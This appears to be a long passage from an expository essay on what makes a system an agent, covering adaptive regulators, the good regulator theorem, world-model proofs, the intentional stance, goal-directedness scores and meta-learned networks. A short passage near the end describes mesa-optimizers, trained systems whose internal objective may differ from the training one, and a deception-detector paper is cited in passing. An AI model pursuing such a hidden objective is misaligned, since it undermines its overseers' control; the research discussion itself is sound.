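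Flint's best example is a tree. If something blocks the sunlight on one side, the tree grows less there. If it loses a limb, it grows another, and if its water source moves, its roots follow. As far as anyone knows, it does all this without internal search, and no machine yet built is as robust.

The tree adapts in sophisticated ways without planning. It is less clear that it pursues a goal in the sense that a driver does, and someone who thinks agency requires a model can deny that it does. To make progress, we need to know what a model adds to a system that already has feedback. Control engineers can test this because they build adaptive controllers both with and without models.

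### Direct and indirect adaptive control

An *indirect* adaptive regulator estimates a model of the plant and calculates its control law from that model. Åström contrasts this with a *direct* regulator, which adjusts the parameters of the control law without estimating the plant separately.

The two can behave identically. Suppose that a deviation y is multiplied by an unknown number a at each step, and that the input simply adds to the result:

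y(t+1) = a y(t) + u(t).

The indirect regulator keeps an estimate â and applies u = −ây, which makes its predicted deviation zero. The direct regulator applies u = −θy and adjusts the gain θ by a rule of thumb. If two successive deviations have the same sign, the correction was too weak, and the rule raises θ. If they have opposite signs, the correction was too strong, and the rule lowers θ.

The direct and indirect regulators do the same calculation. Because the indirect regulator always predicts a deviation of zero, its prediction error equals the next deviation. Recursive least squares multiplies this error by K, which has the same sign as the previous deviation, and adds the result to the estimate â. The estimate therefore rises when successive deviations have the same sign and falls when they have opposite signs. If the direct regulator uses the same step sizes, the two machines match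 exactly. For example, if a is 1.5, the deviation is 1 and both regulators start at 1 with P = 1, both apply −1. They then measure a deviation of 0.5 and raise their number to 1.25, so the next deviation is 0.125 for both. An engineer could load the same program into both machines and change only the comments, calling the number a property of the plant in one and a setting of the controller in the other.

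The difference matters when the plant is more complicated. Åström considers a plant with three unknown numbers, such as

y(t+1) = 0.9 y(t) + 0.5 u(t) + e(t+1) + 0.3 e(t),

where e is random noise. A direct regulator can still fit the equation y(t+1) = θy(t) + u(t), which has only one unknown. Like Åström and Wittenmark's regulator that leaves out part of the noise, it can still settle on the best control law. With these numbers, that means θ = 2.4. As a description of the plant, 2.4 is badly wrong. It implies that an uncorrected deviation would more than double at each step, when it would really shrink by a tenth.

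The regulator still controls the plant as well as possible, but only for the goal it was tuned to. If the deviation is 10 and the operator decides to keep it there, the true equation gives an input of 2, ignoring the noise. The direct regulator's equation gives −14, which would reduce the deviation to 2. A regulator with an accurate model could switch to the new goal immediately, but this one cannot because it has learned a good response for the old goal without learning how its inputs affect the plant.

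Like the MIT rule, direct regulators of this kind work only if their designers know the sign of the plant's response. On a tank with a backwards valve, where a is 1 and b is −1, a gain of 1 turns a deviation of 1 into a deviation of 2. The rule then raises the gain, as it would if the correction had been too weak, and the next deviation is larger still. An indirect regulator that estimates b can recover, but so can Nussbaum's control law, which estimates nothing. A model is therefore not necessary even when the valve is reversed.

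### The good regulator theorem

Perhaps any controller that is good enough must have a model, whether or not its designers gave it one. Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. In their set-up, a system's state and a regulator's response together determine an outcome. The regulator is optimal if it minimizes the outcome's *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

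To see why, suppose a regulator sometimes responds to a given state in one way and sometimes in another. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator is not optimal, because it could make outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall. If they lead to the same outcome, the variation serves no purpose, and the simplest regulator would always respond in the same way.

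*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* uses as its typical example a thermostat that measures random fluctuations in the outside temperature. Suppose the outside air is either cold or mild, and the optimal rule for keeping the room at 20°C is to run the furnace only when the air is cold. Conant and Ashby would call this rule a model of the weather, because the weather determines whether the furnace runs.

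This is a very weak sense of "model". In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth points out that a regulator could copy its input to its output, or even give the same response to every state, and still qualify. The proof also assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system, though *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version without this assumption. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, and described these as unnecessarily complex. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, because a room always at −10°C is as predictable as one always at 20°C.

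The self-tuning regulator doesn't meet the original theorem's assumptions. It can't measure the valve's effect directly, and it isn't optimal, because it doesn't account for the uncertainty in its estimates. Even if it met the assumptions, the theorem would show only that its control inputs depend on the state of the plant in a fixed way, which is also true of a thermostat.

Wentworth proves a stronger result for a regulator that receives information in two stages. It must decide what to store from the first stage before the second stage reveals which task it faces. Suppose it always chooses optimally and stores as little as possible, and the possible tasks are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different choices in at least one of them. Then what it stores must be equivalent to a full probability distribution over the system's states. A driver who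 could be sent anywhere needs a map, but a list of turns is enough for one who always goes to the same office. A self-tuning regulator with one fixed reference is like the second driver and can get by with storing less.

### Being a model and having one

For Conant and Ashby, a regulator is a model of a system if its behaviour mirrors the system's, at least roughly. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, instead say that a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment.

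The observer chooses a set of good states, such as those where the room is between 19°C and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if some of these form a *regulating set*, meaning that once the agent and environment are in one of its states, they never leave the set. Each state in the set pairs an internal state of the agent with a state of the environment. In a given internal state, the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states the regulating set pairs with it. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change in response to new measurements as a reasoner's would, except that the agent may forget things. The beliefs always imply that the goal is being achieved.

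This theorem requires only that time advances in steps and nothing is random, so it applies to a self-tuning regulator on a noise-free tank. The regulator doesn't have to be optimal or observe everything. Suppose a state is good if the deviation is smaller than 5. The regulator from the earlier example, which starts with a deviation of 1 and an estimate of b = 0.5, stays within this limit whether b is really 1 or −1. An observer can therefore choose a regulating set that includes both possibilities, and interpret the regulator as believing that the valve might work either way. This belief differs from the estimate that the regulator stores and acts on.

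The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence and call such models trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, and leave it to future work to separate the trivial parts of a model from the rest. They also emphasise that the observer chooses the goal, the regulating set and the boundary of the agent. Every good regulator has a model in this sense, so having one doesn't help to decide which regulators are agents.

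### What many goals require

The most substantial result applies to agents that can pursue many different goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a *world model* as an estimate of the probability that each action, in each state, leads to each possible next state. The agent receives a goal as input, which may be a long sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. The paper proves that if the agent is competent enough at achieving such goals, anyone who can observe its choices can work out a world model from them.

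The method works like offering someone a series of bets. Suppose a sticky valve opens 70% of the time when the agent presses a button. The agent's first action commits it to one of two goals, either that the valve opens at most r times in ten attempts or that it opens more than r times. If r is 6, the better choice is "more than 6", which has a 65% chance. If r is 7, the better choice is "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. An observer who sees the agent switch goals between r = 6 and r = 7 can infer that the valve opens about 70% of the time. The same method works for any action and state.

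If p is the true probability, p̂ is the estimate, n is the largest number of subgoals and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate compared with an optimal agent, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For instance, if n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate for the sticky valve is off by at most about 0.07. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent observes the state fully and never acts at random. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

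Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't observe everything, and shows that far fewer goals are enough. But Cifuentes notes that if the goals are about the agent's observations instead of the world itself, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. This matters for regulators because they control the reading on a gauge. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav repeatedly reset the environment to recover a more modest model of how the agent's observations will change.

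The theorem doesn't cover a self-tuning regulator with a single goal, because the regulator isn't choosing between many long sequences of subgoals and its tank can be at infinitely many levels. Turning the dial would give it new goals, but they would concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that agents with only immediate goals don't need a world model, since even perfect choices need not reveal any of the probabilities of an action's outcomes.

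An indirect self-tuning regulator has a model because its engineers built one in. The model may be just an equation with one estimated number, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model needs to capture only what is relevant to its purpose. To keep a tank at one level, the regulator may need to model only how the valve affects that level.

Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model. Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, which this view of agency requires.

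Competence at a single goal doesn't require a model. If agency requires one, then some systems that are very good at reaching their targets aren't agents, including Åström's direct regulator. That requirement seems too strict, since the regulator settles on its gain of 2.4 because of how that gain affects the output. But a system that uses an accurate model to choose its actions can pursue a new goal without first learning by trial what works.

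### Verdicts on the six machines

| Machine | What it represents about the effects of its inputs | Agent on this view? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Nothing; its designers knew what a furnace does | No |
| Gain-scheduled autopilot | Nothing; engineers used their own models to fill in the table | No |
| Relay auto-tuner | The plant's critical gain and period, after a test | No; it uses them to set gains, not to predict what an input will do |
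| Self-tuning regulator | An estimate of the plant, if it is indirect | Barely, if indirect, since it looks one step ahead; no, if direct |
| Dual controller | A probability distribution over plants, and what each input might reveal | Yes, if it calculates its inputs while running |
| Recurrent network with frozen weights | Possibly an implicit model in its weights and memory | Only if it uses such a model to choose |

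Ngo predicts that advanced AI systems will end up planning with an implicit model even if nobody builds one in, and Richens and colleagues cite studies that found signs of planning in agents without an explicit model. Whether the test network learns to plan this way probably depends on its training. If its designers always train it to hold a tank at the same level, it may learn only a direct rule. If they also train it to reach many different levels in a given order, through a valve that sometimes sticks, learning what the valve does becomes more useful. The network's weights are frozen in both cases, but only the second network is likely to cope with a sequence of levels that was not in its training.

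## The view that agency depends on how a system is best described

One view holds that a system is an agent to the extent that attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour better than other descriptions do. This view grew out of Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which built a theory of belief and desire on this kind of prediction. For example, someone playing chess against a computer usually doesn't know whether its program contains a model of the game, but can still anticipate many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and working out what a good player would do next. On this view, tuning, probing and internal models matter only if they change which description predicts best.

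### The intentional stance

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The *physical stance* is to work from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, for instance by calculating how far the metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room cools. The *design stance* is to assume that it works as designed, and so predict that the thermostat will switch on the furnace below 65°F. The *intentional stance* is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. The same person can take the intentional stance to play against a chess computer, the design stance to improve its program and the physical stance to repair it.

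In the 1971 article, something is an intentional system only relative to someone trying to predict it. Dennett (1981) sounds more like a realist in *True Believers*. He calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", although only someone who uses the intentional strategy can detect it. He counts anything whose behavior the strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" as a believer in the fullest sense. The two positions are compatible because people choose which strategy to use but not whether its predictions come true.

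The strategy starts by attributing to the system a belief in every truth that matters to it and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation. For the self-tuning regulator that began with the wrong sign for its valve, the explanation is that somebody gave it a bad starting estimate.

Dennett applies the strategy to a thermostat, writing that it turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe the room has reached the desired temperature". In the same passage, he also applies it to clams, to apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come, and to lightning, which according to an electrician always wants to find the best way to ground. If the strategy worked equally well everywhere, its success would not distinguish agents from other systems. Requiring behavior to be "voluminously" predictable helps make this distinction. Attributing beliefs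 and desires to a thermostat yields only a few predictions, all about one switch, and the design stance yields the same ones.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, makes this a requirement. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensations, and Bennett doubts that physiology would reveal anything that unites just these behaviours. The desire for food does unite them, so it adds something. A thermostat seems to fail this requirement, because a single mechanism covers everything it does. A self-tuning regulator does a little better. When the level is too high, it opens the valve in one tank and closes it in another, and the goal of holding the level unites the two responses, although its update equations unite them as well.

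### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. They define a *device* as a rule that gives a system's next output from its past inputs and outputs. They describe an *agent* by a utility function, which scores outcomes, and assume that it usually chooses one of the best actions for that function. An observer starts with a 50% probability for each kind of description. If M_a is the average probability of the observed outputs under all the candidate agents, and M_d is the same for all the candidate devices, Bayes' rule gives

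P(agent | behaviour) = M_a / (M_a + M_d).

The averages are weighted. In the idealised version, a device whose description takes ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), so devices with simpler descriptions count for more. Utility functions can be weighted the same way.

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the command, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the command" are about equally simple. Suppose that the rule takes 20 bits, the goal takes 22, and both predict every switch perfectly. The two-bit difference then makes the odds 4 to 1 that the thermostat is a device rather than an agent, and further observation will not change those odds.

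They tested a simpler version on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible devices reacted to the last move and to whatever was in the next cell. Their likelihoods give these odds:

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 900 to 1 |
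| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | Agent, if agents may switch goals | About 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

A system can therefore take a very inefficient route and still look like an agent, provided its destination is hard to reach by simple reactions. It doesn't have to plan, either. Orseau and colleagues mention AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" takes a few words.

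A weakness of the calculation is that any agent can be rewritten as a device whose program contains the utility function and an optimiser. The optimiser adds only a fixed length, so the device description is never much worse if only length counts. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalising devices for computing time too. Agents are not penalised for their optimisation, however, which might make everything look like an agent, so they suggest lowering the agents' weights to compensate. A dual controller that solves the Bellman equation while it runs is a program containing a cost function and an optimiser, so whether it is classified as an agent or a device may depend on how the observer penalises computation.

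### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It measures how much better an observer can predict a decision by assuming it serves a particular utility function than by assuming every option is equally likely.

Real agents make mistakes, so the observer shouldn't predict the best action every time. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. For a single decision, this gives option d the probability

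p(d) = exp(βU(d)) / Σ exp(βU(d′)),

where U(d) is the expected utility of the option, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the agent picks better ones. If β is zero, the agent chooses at random. With n options, the score is

MEG = max over β of { E[ln p(d)] − ln(1/n) },

where E is the average over what the agent actually does.

Suppose that a controller chooses between heating and cooling and picks the better action 90% of the time. The utility is 1 for the better action and −1 for the worse one. The best fit is β = ln 3, or about 1.10, which makes the predicted probability of the better action exactly 90%. The average log probability is then

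0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.33.

Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.69, so a controller that is right 90% of the time scores 0.37 nats. One that is right 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that is always right scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores zero. Scores add up over decisions, so 100 decisions at 90% give about 37 nats, which favours the goal over chance by roughly 10^16 to 1. The rock that blocks a pipe has only one option, so it scores zero.

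A controller that picks the *worse* action 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because β can be negative. A thermostat with its wires swapped, which reliably heats a hot room, therefore scores as highly for keeping the room at 65°F as a working one. MacDermott and colleagues point out that giving worse-than-random performance a negative score would fix this.

A more serious limitation is that the score compares a goal only with chance, which is easy to outperform. The working thermostat gets the highest possible score, even though the rule "if cold, heat" predicts its behaviour equally well. A high score shows that a goal describes the system well, but showing that it does so better than a rule requires a comparison like that of Orseau and colleagues.

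The score also depends on how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues calculated it for the best possible policy in a small windy grid beside a cliff. When they widened the target from one square to three, the score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more ways of behaving succeeded. Similarly, if a controller keeps a living room between 0°C and 40°C, that is little evidence that it is trying to.

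### When a self-tuner learns or probes

MacDermott and colleagues don't score a self-tuning controller, but their method can be applied to one. Suppose a regulator that can only open or close a valve starts with the wrong sign for the valve's effect, makes one wrong choice, learns from the result and then makes nine right ones. Compared with what would have worked, 90% of its choices were right, which gives a total score of 3.7 nats. A controller that had the correct sign from the start but chose wrongly once in ten times would get the same score.

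The observer could instead include the regulator's ignorance in the problem by making the valve equally likely to work either way. Both options are then equally good at the first step, so the first choice counts neither for nor against the regulator. The other nine choices are all the best ones given what it has measured, and the score rises to 6.2 nats. This version is closer to Dennett, who attributes to a system only the truths its experience has made available. A self-tuner that is still learning looks confused only if the observer expects it to know things it could not have found out.

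The result for probing depends on how far ahead the supposed goal extends. In the two-step example with P = 4, the dual controller first applied 0.87, although its best estimate was zero, and then applied its new best estimate. For simplicity, suppose that its only options at each step are its best estimate and a value 0.87 higher. Choosing the higher value adds 0.75 to the expected loss at that step.

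If the observer assumes that each input serves only to reduce its own immediate loss, the controller makes one bad choice and one good one. No value of β predicts this pair better than chance, so the score is zero. If the observer assumes that the controller minimises its total loss, both choices are the best available and the score is the highest possible, 2 ln 2 (1.39 nats). The behaviour is the same in both cases, and probing looks suboptimal only when the assumed goal is too short-sighted.

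The score is less good at distinguishing means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a target only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as highly for that variable as for the target. For example, suppose a regulator's valve affects the final gauge reading only through the level in the tank. If the gauge's errors are random, the regulator scores at least as highly for the level as for the reading. Kenton and colleagues' causal tests identified the reading as the goal because they cut the link between the level and the reading.

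### Whether goal-directedness can be objective

Abel and colleagues hold that agency depends on four choices an observer makes beforehand, and they call a set of such choices a *frame*. The observer must decide where the system's boundary lies, whether the system is the source of its own actions, what counts as having a goal, and what counts as adapting. For example, an observer can count a person's stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. An observer can also say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so.

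They call these choices arbitrary, but their own discussion suggests choosing the frame that predicts or explains most. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. Even if agency depends on a frame, people who use the same frame can still agree about it. Similarly, a train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but two people who measure from the same place will get the same answer.

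Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their cases modify an example in which MacDermott and colleagues score a mouse for moving towards cheese:

- There is no cheese in the grid, so wandering at random does as well as any other strategy.
- A stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so its behaviour can't differ from the best possible behaviour.
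- A black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

Rajcic and Søgaard think such cases make the definition too permissive, because every behaviour is optimal in them. But all three cases score zero, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly acknowledge, because no choice affects the outcome. A regulator would likewise score zero for keeping a tank from spilling if an overflow pipe prevented spills whatever the valve did.

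A different problem is that a mouse may search hard for cheese that isn't there, like Perry's person with the missing pin, and still score zero. A low score means that this setting provides no evidence of the goal, not that the mouse lacks it. An experimenter could test for the goal by putting cheese in the next grid.

Their question about *granularity* is harder. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Many goals predict the same behaviour in any one setting. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that many similar attributions of belief may also give identical predictions, which makes the problem worse. Experiments such as offering the mouse bread can rule out some candidates, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

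Examining a system's internals may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that goals have no distinctive signature in the weights, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. The experiment doesn't establish this, since another method might have found a signature that theirs missed.

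The best reply is that a measure can be relative to a stated goal and still be informative. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says that the measure makes the interpretation explicit. One observer might score a thermostat for keeping the room at 65°F and another for burning as much gas as possible. They would get different numbers without disagreeing. Once they have fixed the goal, the setting and the rival description, the score is a matter of fact that anyone can check. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions, but they rule out a single number that describes a system regardless of the question.

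### Measurements on language models

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness so as to separate the two:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement is noisy. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only task, and then simulate the towers it would build with the same accuracy. If random towers average 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would give 17 cm, and the model's own towers average 16 cm, its score is 0.5 because it achieved half the possible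 gain over random. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but started building without doing so. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

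These scores concern only the goal in the prompt. Training may also have taught the models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing brevity effectively. The method also requires researchers to decide what counts as an ability. For example, a self-tuning regulator may be using its abilities fully, unless they include taking its own uncertainty into account when it plans.

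Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine behavioural evidence with evidence from inside the model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, navigate text mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, and when the model needed a key to open a door, it got the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Describing the model as wanting to reach the goal therefore works well, but adding that it is drawn to keys predicts its mistakes better.

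They also trained separate classifiers to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map that included the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Like reading the valve estimate out of a self-tuning regulator, this lets an observer judge a move by the information the system had. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes reading sub-goals out of language models, changing them, and checking whether the output then fits the new sub-goal. Such interventions provide evidence about what causes the behaviour, as well as about which description predicts it.

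Counting how often a system mentions its goal is much weaker evidence, because a system can pursue a goal without mentioning it. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) reports that Gemini referred explicitly to the endgame in 58.5% of its plans in the board game Risk, compared with 3.1% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. Turns with such language gained more territory on average, 5.2 against 4.1. But Gemini used it more when it already held more territory, so the language may partly reflect success instead of causing it.

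### Verdicts on the six machines

| Machine | How a goal compares with other descriptions | Agent on this view? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A one-line rule is as short and predicts as well | Borderline |
| Gain-scheduled autopilot | A goal is shorter than the table, but predicts wrongly if someone crosses the aileron wires | Slightly, in normal flight |
| Relay auto-tuner | The test procedure predicts the oscillation better than any goal does | No during a test; borderline afterwards |
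| Self-tuning regulator | A goal covers many plants, but a few lines of equations do too, and more exactly | Slightly |
| Dual controller | Minimising total cost explains inputs that would otherwise fill a large table | Yes, unless the observer counts its optimiser as a simple device |
| Recurrent network with frozen weights | A goal is far shorter than a list of weights | Yes, where the goal predicts well |

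The network may have a stronger claim to agency on this view than on any other, because the view allows an agent's weights to be frozen. Like AlphaGo's policy network, it can be a fixed mechanism whose behaviour people predict most easily from its goal. But a narrow range of tests can make the verdict unreliable. A network trained on valves of both signs and one trained only on normal valves might get the same score in tanks with normal valves, although the goal of holding the level would predict only the first network's behaviour with a backwards valve. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest calculating the score under deliberate changes to the environment, which would bring their measure closer to the causal test.

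## Which part is the agent: the controller, the tuner or the designer

A self-tuning regulator has a fast feedback loop, in which the control law moves the valve, and a slow one, in which the estimator changes the control law. If the valve reverses, "the system" may or may not adapt, depending on whether the term refers to the fast loop, both loops, or the regulator and the engineers who maintain it. People who disagree about the six machines are sometimes talking about different systems.

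### Two loops in one regulator

Kenton and colleagues analyse an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those predictions to choose actions. Their algorithm identifies both as agents. The critic's goal is to predict accurately, and the actor's is to choose actions that the critic rates highly. If the environment changes while an experimenter holds the critic fixed, the actor behaves as before. But in a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic, there is only one agent, and its goal is the reward.

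The regulator has a similar structure, with the estimator as critic and the control law as actor. If someone fixes the estimate at 1 and reverses the valve, the control law stays the same, so the law alone isn't an agent on the causal definition. The estimator responds to the valve, but its goal is accurate prediction, which it could achieve just as well while the tank overflowed. Only the estimator and the control law together keep the level at the reference.

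The answer also depends on the time scale. Kenton and colleagues assume that their mouse learns only between episodes, so whatever it does within an episode counts as following a fixed policy. Suppose the regulator takes a measurement every minute, and engineers restart it each morning with its original estimates. If an episode lasts a minute, the regulator changes its policy from one episode to the next. If an episode lasts a day, its policy never changes, because the regulator starts every day with the same rule for turning measurements into inputs. If a valve reverses at noon, the shorter episode seems the better choice, since the regulator has to recover that afternoon.

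*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is not an objective feature of a system. But whether a system is an agent has an objective answer once the observer has chosen which parts and which period to consider, just as a train's speed is objective once a frame of reference is chosen.

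### The thermostat and its designer

Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only together with its designers, who would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms. They say that a frozen policy is not generally an agent but that the process of training it is, because that process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They call it "an important insight" that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

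Looking beyond the controller to its designer or tuner helps explain why the controller works. A thermostat's wires are the right way round because its designer wanted a warm room, and nothing in the thermostat itself accounts for this. Considering the designer or tuner can also help with prediction. Suppose a factory controls a valve with a network that it retrains every night on the day's measurements and freezes every morning. If the valve reverses, that day's network will not adapt, but the next day's may handle the reversed valve correctly. An inspector who examined only one day's network would not predict this.

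The designer is already an agent, whatever they design. If bottles had wider necks, manufacturers would make wider caps, so a bottle cap together with its manufacturer also passes the test. We therefore learn very little about the thermostat by testing it together with its designer. The nightly training program is a better case, because it can respond to the effects of the network's actions without anyone deciding what to change. So the claim seems insightful about training but rather weak about designers.

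*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* argues that if an outside agent must draw the line between a system and its surroundings, something else must draw the line around that agent, and so on without end. This regress seems avoidable, since an engineer who draws a line around a regulator is only describing it. But the paper also requires an agent to determine its own goals or norms. The regulator doesn't choose its reference and the training program doesn't choose its score, so only the designers qualify as agents by this standard.

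### Selection and control

Training a controller and running it are different kinds of optimisation. In *Selection vs Control*, the AI researcher Abram Demski describes a *selection* process as one that can try any candidate and get feedback on it, with only the final choice mattering. A *control* process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt, and every action counts. Demski counts playing a row of slot machines as control because the gambler wins or loses on each try. By that reasoning, Ashby's homeostat is also a controller, even though it tries one setting after another, because each bad setting throws its magnets off centre.

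Training a network on simulated tanks is selection, since it doesn't matter how many overflow, while running the trained network on a real tank is control. A system can do both at once, as a chess program does when it searches through many moves before making one. Demski suspects that the distinction may be more between ways of analysing a system than between kinds of system.

The essay responds to an article about *mesa-optimizers*, which are trained systems that search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside them. That objective could differ from the one used in training. Demski points out that this definition leaves out powerful controllers that don't search, such as plants, and thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before they begin to search.

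### A network that learns with frozen weights

The recurrent network is the hardest of the six machines to classify because training can give it a way of learning that still works after its weights are frozen. Duan, Schulman and colleagues showed how to do this in *RL²* (2016). At each step, their network receives the latest observation, its last action, the resulting reward and a signal that marks the end of an episode. Training consists of *trials*, each a series of episodes in one randomly chosen environment. The network keeps its memory between episodes but starts each trial with a blank memory.

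Training maximises the total reward over a trial, and the network gets more reward if it identifies its environment early. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as two stages of learning in a single network. The slow stage changes the weights, and the fast stage changes only the memory.

A much simpler rule shows how memory can do the adapting. Suppose a controller for the tank applies

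u = −0.5 h y,

where y is the deviation and h is a stored number, either 1 or −1, that changes sign whenever the deviation has grown. There is no noise, h is 1, and the deviation is 1 when someone reverses the valve. The deviation grows to 1.5, h becomes −1, and the next deviations are 0.75 and 0.375. The controller recovers from the reversal within one episode, although the rule itself never changes.

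Duan and colleagues tested their networks on simulated slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. With 5 machines and 10 tries, the network won 6.7 times on average, compared with 5.0 for random play and 6.6 for the Gittins index. The Gittins index is a method of calculating the best strategy, though they had to approximate it. With 50 machines and 500 tries, the network won 438.9 times on average, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. Training the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy closed this gap, so the training method caused the shortfall, not a lack of memory.

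Four years later, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared such networks with *Bayes-optimal* agents, which update their beliefs by the laws of probability and make the best choices given those beliefs. The comparison used ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks, all simple enough for the best strategy to be known. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents, so on the slot machines they balanced exploring against exploiting what they had learned, much as a dual controller does.

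They also compared the networks' internal states with those of the optimal agent. After training, they could translate each state of the network into a state of the optimal agent and get nearly the same output. Translating in the other direction worked less well, probably because the networks store more than they need. For predicting coin tosses, the optimal agent stores only the numbers of heads and tails, while a network may also distinguish heads-tails-heads from tails-heads-heads. The states of untrained networks also translated fairly well, presumably because those networks store almost everything, so the match in outputs is better evidence than the match in states.

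None of this shows that the networks are learned optimisers. The optimal player on the simplest slot machines only has to count wins and losses on each machine, and could look up the best choice in a table. A network that does the same has learned to learn, but it needn't search through plans. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the similarly limited claim that when a frozen network does better on a new task as it gains experience, the only plausible explanation seems to be that its weights carry out some kind of reinforcement learning. Even that claim is doubtful for language models.

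### Language models that adapt in context

A language model's weights usually stay the same while people use it, but its *context*, the text it is working from, can include a record of what it has tried. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "in-context reinforcement learning" for solving new tasks using such records, without changing any weights.

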